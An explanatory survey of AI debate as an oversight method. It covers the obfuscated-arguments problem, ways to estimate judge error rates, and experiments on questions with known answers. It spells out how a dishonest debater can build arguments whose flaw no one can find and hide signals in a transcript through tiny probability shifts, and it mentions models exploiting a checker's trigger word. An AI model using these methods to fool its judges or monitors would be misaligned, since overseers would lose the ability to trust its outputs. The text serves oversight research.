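# Estimating how often AI debate fails when its failures are hard to detect

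## AI debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. AI safety researchers developed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. Training rewards the winner, so a wrong verdict teaches a system to argue for wrong answers. It is hard to measure how often verdicts are wrong, because people would use debate on questions whose answers nobody can look up, and because some false arguments can win even though nobody, including the opposing debater, can locate the flaw.

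### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge the results of others they can't perform, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They can do neither for harder tasks, where an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches something a human judge can decide.

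In their version, both debaters see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, so they may give the same one. After training, a user can take the answer without running the debate.

Irving and colleagues use the running example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not a full list of considerations. They compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch one game to the end, count the score and conclude that the winner is probably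 the stronger player. Similarly, one path through the tree of all possible arguments is evidence about the whole tree, provided that both debaters choose their best move at every point.

Debate depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate," that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper treats this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

A counting problem shows why the claim seemed plausible. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number $2^n$. The judge cannot check that, so Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again points to the false part, and after about $n$ rounds they are arguing over a single number, which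 the judge tests for primality. The judge has done some addition and one test instead of $2^n$ tests. Debate gets its power from this recursion, in which each round takes up one disputed sub-claim from the round before.

Irving and colleagues also proved a general result about a judge whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. By checking proposed answers directly, this judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a far larger class and contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so in the prime-counting game Bob always knows which half is false.

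The only experiment in the paper used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images.

### Proposer-critic debate and consultancy

Many recent experiments give the two debaters different jobs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies proposer-critic debate, in which the proposer produces an answer and argues for it, the critic decides whether to agree or disagree, and the judge then rules on the proposer's answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related format to train a model, but there the critic's reward depends on defeating the answer. One copy of the model solves a mathematics problem,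 another writes a critique, and a weaker judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes it receives, and the critic's is $1 - r$.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the recursion with a more practical example from software. They imagine one debater writing a large change to a program and the other reviewing it. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first debater defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer disputes one call to a library. The first debater then cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the installed version differs from the documented one. The judge can check which version is installed without understanding the rest of the code.

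To measure what the opponent contributes, researchers need a comparison without one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used a comparison they called consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge, who can ask questions but hears no rebuttal. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which the system knows more than the person rating it and may be misleading. Elasky and colleagues think this weakens the baseline, because a consultant that must defend an answer it would not endorse tends to do so badly. They use "open" consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer. Consultancy also resembles ordinary AI use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's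 position, with nobody arguing the other side.

### Debates about physics

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. *Writeup*, a February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who did not. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

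Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when capable and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the case. So the team imposed the recursive structure, in which each debater broke a position into a few claims, the opponent objected, and the next round dealt with only one objection. The dishonest debater then turned to vague wording, such as using "the iceberg" to include the air bubble when defending one step and exclude it when defending another. To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, who does not yet know which meaning will be convenient.

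Barnes ran into a remaining difficulty while playing both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must travel equally far from both, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, to argue that the distances differ. The honest side was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

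By December 2020, the main finding was that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, meaning an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*). Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has some small chance of being the flawed one. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments were available for every physics question they were studying.

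The researchers screened the judges, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They published worked examples and a general method, but said they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether a fresh reader could find the flaws. The report is good evidence that skilled people can construct obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, but it gives no error rate because it doesn't count how many debates obfuscation decided.

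### How to build an obfuscated argument

The method starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, whether or not it is true. The debater looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough that anyone who accepts it can be led to the answer, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater asserts the sub-claim and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure on the resulting claims.

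Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic that shows exactly where the error goes. Let $F$ be the false conclusion and $A$ a statement with an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- $A$
- $A \Rightarrow F$

Exactly one of them is false. If $A$ is true, the second fails, because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If $A$ is false, the first fails and the second holds, since in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Under challenge, the debater takes a new coin-flip statement $B$ and replaces the claim $A$ with two others:

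- $B \Rightarrow A$
- $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$

If $A$ was true, both of these are true. If $A$ was false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on $B$. The claim $A \Rightarrow F$ splits in the same way with another statement $C$. There are now four claims, one of which is false, and each has a one in four probability of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims and halves that probability. Ten rounds give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ claims, only one of which is false.

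The dishonest debater does not know which claim is false either, so cross-examination cannot reveal it. The honest debater has to choose one branch in each round and, according to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), can do no better than guess at random. With two branches per round, ten guesses in a row lead to the false claim with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Following a single path limits how much the judge has to check, but it is a poor way to search for a flaw when nobody knows where the flaw is.

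Barnes and colleagues had already worked out in February that even the counting game fails under these conditions. Suppose the debaters can count exactly over short intervals but must estimate over long ones, and happen to know the true total for one long interval. The dishonest debater adds a small number $k$ to that total and splits the excess evenly between the two halves, where it is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimates. The honest debater therefore has to pick a half blindly. The argument contains roughly $k$ errors, and each blind pick discards half of the remaining errors, so if there are many more rounds than $\log_2 k$, the debate will most likely end on an interval where the dishonest count is correct.

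### The RSA-2048 example

The clearest example of the standoff is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large secret primes, has any prime factors other than itself. It does, and the honest debater can show this with a primality test, a fast procedure that recognizes composite numbers without finding their factors. Barnes and Christiano sketch a two-step proof that the test works: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly.

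The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than $X$ and that it has none larger than $X$. The choice of $X$ makes both claims look equally doubtful.

At least one of the steps must be false, and the honest debater knows it. But a debater who could reliably identify the false step could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that. So the honest debater can say only that some step of the other argument is false, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the primality proof. If they break the steps down further, they keep reaching statements that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

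A June 2024 post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, restates the example with many intervals. The dishonest debater splits the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, but the opponent must check them all.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate in practice. A judge could learn that testing for primality is easy and factoring is hard. The judge would then count an opponent's failure to find a mistake as evidence for the primality proof, but would learn nothing from it about the list of missing factors. The physics arguments worried them more because they could find no comparable clue there.

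### What the judge sees

The judge faces a long, complicated argument whether it is honest or obfuscated, and the debaters disagree about whether the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs of an obfuscated argument and found reasons to distrust each one. An obfuscated argument does not reflect how anyone came to believe its conclusion, but honest experts also often have to replace an intuition with steps a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any step is wrong, but the same was true of the honest arguments they drew up. Two of these had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final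 claim.

A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that the expert's suspicion may rest only on a feeling, developed over many physics problems, that setting up a problem this way gets messy. A judge without that experience cannot check that feeling.

Spot checks do little to help. Suppose an argument has $N = 1{,}000$ steps, one of them false, and the judge can examine $k = 20$ of them, picked at random. The chance of finding the flaw is

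$$\frac{k}{N} = \frac{20}{1{,}000} = 2\%.$$

The judge would need 500 checks for an even chance of finding the flaw, and 950 for a 95% chance. The judge also learns little from a clean result. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to hide one flaw. A sound argument always passes all 20 checks, and a flawed one passes with probability 0.98, so after 20 clean checks the judge should put the probability that the argument is sound at $1/(1 + 0.98)$, or 50.5%.

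Random checking works much better if a false conclusion requires many false steps. With 100 bad steps among the 1,000, the same 20 checks find at least one about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong, which requires the argument to be short or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. If judges could check every step, the debaters could write out their full arguments for inspection, and the recursion would save no work.

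The judge has to decide even when the opponent cannot show a flaw in an argument. Under the February 2020 rules, such an argument stood, so a debater could win by obfuscating. A judge who instead rejects whatever the opponent calls doubtful will also reject correct answers that need long arguments. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is meant to limit this problem.

When a judge accepts a wrong answer because of an obfuscated argument, the transcript contains a long argument, an opponent's general doubt, and a number of checked steps, all of them correct. A debate in which the judge rightly accepted a true answer over a dishonest objection can leave the same record. Rereading the transcript doesn't help unless the reader can find a flaw that two expert debaters could not. Anyone who estimated the error rate by searching transcripts for visible mistakes would count both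 debates as successes.

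## What the error rate is, and why debate records do not reveal it

The error rate is the probability that a debate ends in a wrong verdict. It belongs to a particular set-up, not to debate in general. Write $Q$ for a set of questions, $D$ for a pair of debaters and $J$ for a judge. Under fixed rules, the error rate is

$$e(Q, D, J) = \Pr(\text{the verdict is wrong})$$

for a question drawn at random from $Q$. The probability also covers chance in the models' outputs, since the same debaters may argue the same question differently on another run.

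The error rate can vary greatly with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 picked the false statement 9.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 21.1%, and human judges 42.4%. The human figure is not fully comparable, because the study was designed so that about half of the people started with a false belief about the topic. Comparing the two models is fairer, because both picked the true statement about 85% of the time before the debate. Afterward, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 5.5 percentage points higher and Sonnet 4's was about 6 points lower, though Sonnet 4's drop was just short of statistical significance.

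The error rate also depends on the debaters and the questions. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) studied models that check answers without a debate. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. On harder questions, checkers rejected more correct answers, often because they tried to solve the problem themselves and got it wrong, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend.

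### False acceptance and false rejection

A single error rate combines two kinds of mistake: accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. *VeRA* (2026) compares a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers to mathematics problems. Averaged over three runs, debate had an overall error rate of about 12%, but it accepted only 3 of the 137 wrong answers (2%) and rejected 21 of the 58 correct ones (36%). The single judge accepted about 25 wrong answers and rejected about 28 correct ones. Debate removed most of the false acceptances but only a quarter of the false rejections, and it used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one.

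Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the more important error when verdicts serve as training rewards. It rewards a model for flawed reasoning, while false rejection only withholds a reward the model had earned. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, supports this but adds that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment the survey describes, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python," and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The model did not exploit another trigger that worked only half the time.

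For random errors, the evidence that false acceptances are worse than false rejections is weak. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs on programming tasks with many combinations of the two error rates. With 5% false acceptances and 50% false rejections, the best score was 0.896, and swapping the rates lowered it to 0.878. But with 15% false acceptances and 50% false rejections, swapping the rates raised the score from 0.860 to 0.886. These runs used one random seed, and the paper concludes that they do not establish which error is preferable in general.

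Errors from obfuscated arguments are unlikely to be random. A debater that learned a general method for constructing such arguments, like the one Barnes and Christiano gave, could reuse it on many questions. Training can therefore raise the false acceptance rate, so a low rate before training is only limited reassurance.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Both kinds of error concern only the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debate can reach the right verdict while a debater uses the transcript for some other purpose. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe. There may be many sound ways to do this, and the debater can choose evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage, though the judge never asked about the cause.

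They prove a version of this for a formal protocol in which debater A works through a long computation and, at each of $T$ steps, states the probability that the next bit is 1. Debater B can dispute any of these probabilities, and the judge settles the dispute by sampling. Sampling is inexact, so the protocol has to tolerate small discrepancies. A can use that tolerance to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact by adding a small amount $\Delta$ to every probability if the fact is true and subtracting it if the fact is false.

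If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ sets the precision of the protocol, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's true probability of answering yes. But the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until it levels off. This growth can be slow. The protocol requires $d$ to be at least 150, so $\Delta$ must be below about 0.0004, and $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after more than five million steps. A debater choosing among true facts about a bridge would probably need fewer steps.

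Holland and colleagues partly fix the problem by letting B object to a consistent drift over the last $W$ steps, which exposes shifts of at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$. The window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any shift that the original protocol tolerated. A longer window gives the judge more work, and even smaller shifts remain possible. An error rate of zero would not rule out this kind of influence.

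### One equation in three unknowns

Now suppose that a company has used proposer-critic debate on thousands of questions without reference answers. It knows how often the judge accepted the proposer's answer, and nothing else about who was right. Let $p$ be the share of the proposed answers that are correct, $s$ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the probability that the judge accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate is

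$$a = ps + (1-p)f.$$

The first term counts correct answers that the judge accepts and the second counts false acceptances. The error rate uses the same three quantities in a different combination:

$$e = p(1-s) + (1-p)f.$$

The company observes $a$, which gives it one equation in three unknowns. An acceptance rate of 80% fits all of the following cases:

| Correct answers proposed ($p$) | Correct answers accepted ($s$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Acceptance rate | Error rate | Accepted answers that are wrong |
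|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 85% | 35% | 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 50% | 95% | 65% | 80% | 35% | 41% |

In the top row the judge makes no mistakes. In the bottom row about two in five accepted answers are wrong, but the company's log of verdicts would look the same. Even if we assume that the judge is at least as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, the error rate could still be anything from 0 to 80%. It would be 80% if every proposed answer were wrong and the judge accepted 80% of them.

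Running more debates estimates $a$ more precisely but does not provide a second equation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same equation for AI judges in general and warns against reading the acceptance rate as the share of correct answers. The two are equal if the judge is perfect or if the two kinds of error cancel out. Changes in the acceptance rate are no easier to interpret. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, the judge's approval went up while the model's accuracy went down.

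A real case comes close to the bottom row of the table. In one experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 debated 119 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.5 as judge. Their percentages imply that the judge accepted 71 of the 72 correct answers and 22 of the 47 wrong ones. So it accepted 78% of all answers, and 24% of those it accepted were wrong. Elasky and colleagues could identify the wrong answers only because the benchmark supplies the correct solutions.

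Adding judges can provide more equations. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show that the pattern of agreement among three judges is enough to recover $p$, $s$ and $f$, provided each judge is better than chance and their errors are independent given the truth. Two judges are generally too few. Independence is hard to believe when arguments are obfuscated, because if one judge cannot find a flaw, the others will probably miss it too.

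### The representativeness assumption

Every method of estimating the error rate therefore adds information from outside the debate records, such as a reference answer, an expert's ruling, the position of a planted flaw, or a trend measured on easier questions. This information can be faulty. If an expert mislabels some answers, the measured $s$ and $f$ describe agreement with the expert, not with the truth, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

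Even faultless information usually comes from test questions, whereas the company cares about its target questions. Carrying the result from one to the other requires a representativeness assumption:

$$e_{\text{target}} = e_{\text{test}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is either zero or a known amount. If testers know only that $\delta$ lies between two limits, they get a range for the target error rate. If they know nothing about $\delta$, the test result puts no limit on the target error rate.

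The overall error rate measured in one setting is a poor estimate for another, because it depends on $p$. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the AI answers. In a small test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have an error rate below 10% with no oversight. On questions that the same model got right only 40% of the time, the error rate would be 60%.

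A common alternative is to measure $s$ and $f$ separately and assume that only those carry over to the target questions. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends such measures for AI judges because they stay stable when the mix of right and wrong answers changes. Given $s$ and $f$, one can solve the acceptance equation for $p$, a correction that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. But this stability holds only if the target questions produce the same kinds of right and wrong answers as the test questions. Zhou and colleagues found that the same checker missed 32% of one model's wrong answers and 83% of another's, so this condition can fail badly.

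Ameur and colleagues work out how large the resulting mistake is. If testers measure $s_0$ and $f_0$ but the true values on the target questions are $s$ and $f$, then with enough data their estimate of $p$ is off by

$$B = \frac{p(s - s_0) + (1-p)(f - f_0)}{s_0 - f_0}.$$

In the bottom row of the table, $p = 0.5$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.65$. If the testers measured $s$ correctly but estimated $f$ at only 0.10, then $B = (0.5 \times 0.55)/0.85$, or about 0.32. They would conclude that 82% of the proposed answers were correct, when the true share is 50%. They would also estimate that about 2% of accepted answers were wrong, when 41% are.

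Averages can shift like this even when the judge treats every case the same way. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of judges that graded AI agents on web tasks. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the agents' records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but error rates measured mostly on short records would not fit an agent that produced long ones.

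If some target cases resemble nothing in the test set, no correction formula can recover $p$ exactly. Ameur and colleagues show that $p$ can then lie anywhere in an interval as wide as the share of such cases. In their example, that share was 20%, and the success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. If no target case resembles a test case, the interval runs from 0 to 100%. They recommend having people label a random sample of the target cases, which worked well in their simulations but requires people who can tell whether the answers are right.

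### Why obfuscation threatens the assumption

Testers choose questions that are easy to score, such as programming problems with tests or puzzles with stored solutions. The check used for scoring may also give the critic a short argument against a wrong answer, such as an input on which a program fails. Flaws are hard to hide in a short argument. Most target questions have no such check, and the arguments about them may be much longer. So $f$ could be low on the test questions and much higher on the target questions, even with the same debaters and judge.

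Even questions that are easy to score show a hint of this. Elasky and colleagues found that critics objected to a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of debates on logic puzzles and in 3.0% to 10.7% of debates on programming problems. They think the rates differ because anyone can check an invented objection to a puzzle solution against several worked examples, while a false account of what a program does is easy to make plausible. The two sets of debates used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

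Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that oversight methods may do well in experiments only because the experiments use subjects with known answers. They also note that most such experiments tell a model to argue for a wrong answer and assume that it does so about as well as a model actually trying to deceive. If it argues less well, the measured $f$ will be too low even on perfectly chosen questions.

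A question with a known answer may still need a long argument. The physics questions and the RSA-2048 question that Barnes and Christiano discussed all have known answers, yet they leave room for obfuscated arguments. Testers can therefore score some questions on which obfuscation is possible, but they have to choose those questions for the length and difficulty of the arguments, not only because the answers are easy to look up.

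## Testing debate on questions with verified answers

The most direct way to measure an error rate is to run debates on questions whose answers the testers already know. The testers hide the reference answers from the debaters and the judge, run the debates, and compare each verdict with the truth. In proposer-critic debate, this gives four counts. Let $W_a$ and $W_r$ be the numbers of wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected, and let $C_a$ and $C_r$ be the same for correct answers. Then

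$$f = \frac{W_a}{W_a + W_r}, \qquad s = \frac{C_a}{C_a + C_r}, \qquad e = \frac{W_a + C_r}{W_a + W_r + C_a + C_r}.$$

Only wrong answers count toward $f$, so a test with a strong proposer may measure it poorly. If the proposer gets 95% of 1,000 questions right, only 50 debates provide information about false acceptance. Testers can get more such debates by assigning the proposer wrong answers to defend, but its arguments for them may be unrealistically weak.

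### Early experiments

In 2024, two groups ran tests of this kind in which the debaters had to defend opposite answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. AI judges chose the wrong answer 52% of the time without help and 24% of the time after a debate. For human judges, the rates were 40% and 12%.

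The debaters could show the judge quotations that software had checked against the story. The judge mainly lacked information, which accurate quotations supplied. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks. In some of these, such as mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy on those tasks, but it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering on their own. These tasks are closer to the intended use of debate, in which the judge can read the whole argument but may not be able to evaluate it.

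### Programming problems and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems from the CodeContests+ benchmark and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the task is to find the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The proposer and the critic ran on the same model, and a weaker model judged. The researchers scored the programs with hidden tests and checked each puzzle solution against a stored grid. Neither the debaters nor the judge could run the hidden tests.

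The researchers compared debate with open consultancy using macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of correct answers that the judge accepted with the share of accepted answers that were correct. The researchers calculated the same score for wrong answers and averaged the two. They avoided plain accuracy because the proposers were right 60% to 74% of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate.

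Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five debater-judge pairings:

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy (points) | Error rate | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Correct answers rejected ($1-s$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 8% | 22% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 19% | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 12% | 33% | 5% |
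| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 17% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 22% | 43% | 11% |

In the three pairings that improved, debate reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Those figures are shares of all debates, including those about correct answers, where a false acceptance is impossible. For the larger Qwen pairing, false acceptances fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all debates. But only about 26% of the proposed answers were wrong, so the judge still accepted 33% of the wrong ones. The last two columns of the table apply the same conversion to the counts in the paper's appendix. Even in the best pairing, the judge accepted more than one in five wrong answers.

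The critics missed many of these errors, agreeing with 22% to 53% of the wrong answers depending on the pairing. If the proposer and the critic both endorse a wrong program and the judge accepts it, the record contains no dispute.

### Why debate helped some judges

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the pairings. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer, and the judge had to check the critic's objection for itself.

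One programming problem was to find a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes sum to a given $s$. The proposer's program treated every $s$ from $n$ up to a maximum as possible, although the true minimum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

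In another debate, the critic raised an equally useful objection, correctly telling the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that the program failed for $n = 0$. The judge replied with a table of checks that listed a special case for $n = 0$ that the program did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judges had done so in 91% to 100% of the reviewed verdicts after debates. For gpt-oss-20B, the share was 82% after consultancy but only 31% after debate, and for Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked the reviewer's labels. With five pairings, it is hard to tell which condition matters more, because both failed in the same two. The three successful pairings were also the most capable.

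A large gain over consultancy can also reflect a poor baseline. On the larger Qwen pairing, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut it to 3.3 points, and making both changes cut it to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. Each time, the gain shrank because consultancy improved, while debate's own macro-F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. Estimates of how often debate fails should therefore use $f$ and $s$ directly rather than the gain.

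These failures were mostly simpler than obfuscation. In at least 89% of the false acceptances on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of against the examples. Removing the rebuttals barely changed the verdicts in the successful pairings, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. The test therefore hardly used the recursion that obfuscated arguments exploit. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem of obfuscated arguments does not directly apply to their protocol. Their results show that judges often miss flaws that someone could have found, but provide little evidence about flaws that neither debater can find.

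### Sources of verified answers

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal chose programming for their debate experiments because tests can check thousands of answers with little effort. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include, and they apply only to answers that a computer can run. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments, the three explain that they ultimately care about tasks like research proposals and long projects, where they couldn't have told whether the judge's verdicts were right.

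Exam questions cover many more subjects. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions from three expert-level exams. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one of them had the reference answer. Weak judges were right 19.6% of the time alone and 49.2% after a debate. A judge who always sided with the better debater in each pair would have been right about 65% of the time.

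The error rate of about 51% applies only to disputed questions. The selection removed easy questions that both models got right and questions on which both gave the same wrong answer. The second omission matters more for undetected failures. Jiang and colleagues also tried a cooperative protocol in which the models could change their answers. When the models agreed in the end, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Such a judge would accept almost any error that both models shared. Testers who want an overall error rate should therefore choose their questions before they know whether the debaters disagree.

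Computer-checked proofs can provide reference answers for much harder questions. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof precisely enough for a small program to check every step. AI systems now produce such proofs for results that most mathematicians outside the specialty could not judge. Testers could ask debaters whether a mathematical statement is true, let them argue in ordinary language, and keep the formal proof or disproof hidden. Proofs are especially useful for studying obfuscation because the testers would know that any argument for the wrong conclusion was flawed, even if neither they nor the debaters could find the flaw.

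The checker guarantees only the statement as written in the formal language. If that statement leaves out a condition from the original question, the proof can be valid and the reference answer still wrong. Testers also have to consider which statements get proofs, because statements that AI systems managed to settle may be easier to argue about honestly than those that remain open.

Testers can also use the outcomes of future events as reference answers. For example, they can hold a debate about whether a drug trial will succeed and wait for the result. Nobody can have memorized the answer, because it does not exist yet. But a wrong forecast doesn't prove that the judge reasoned badly. If an event has probability $q$ given everything anyone could know beforehand, the best possible yes-or-no verdict is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which is 30% for an event with a 70% chance.

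Testers can partly solve this by asking the judge for a probability and scoring it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose many events each have a 70% chance of happening. A judge that always says 70% will have an average score of $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If a debater persuades the judge to always say 95%, the average rises to about 0.27. With enough forecasts, the testers can detect that the judge's forecasts got worse, but they cannot tell which individual debates were responsible.

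### Wrong reference answers

Faulty reference answers can distort a result considerably, as Elasky and colleagues found when they tested debate on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. After debates, the judge accepted 90% of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced the increase to unclear instructions and faulty tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range. From January 1 to January 10, that makes ten dates, but the test expected nine. The judge sensibly accepted both debaters' programs, which returned ten dates and therefore failed the test.

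The researchers then used AI models to review every task, with the debate transcripts as a guide. The first stage of the review flagged problems in 646 tasks, or 57%. The problems included 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them.

A simple formula shows how the distortion arises. Let $m$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct. The judge accepts those with probability $s$, so the testers will measure

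$$f_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)f + ms.$$

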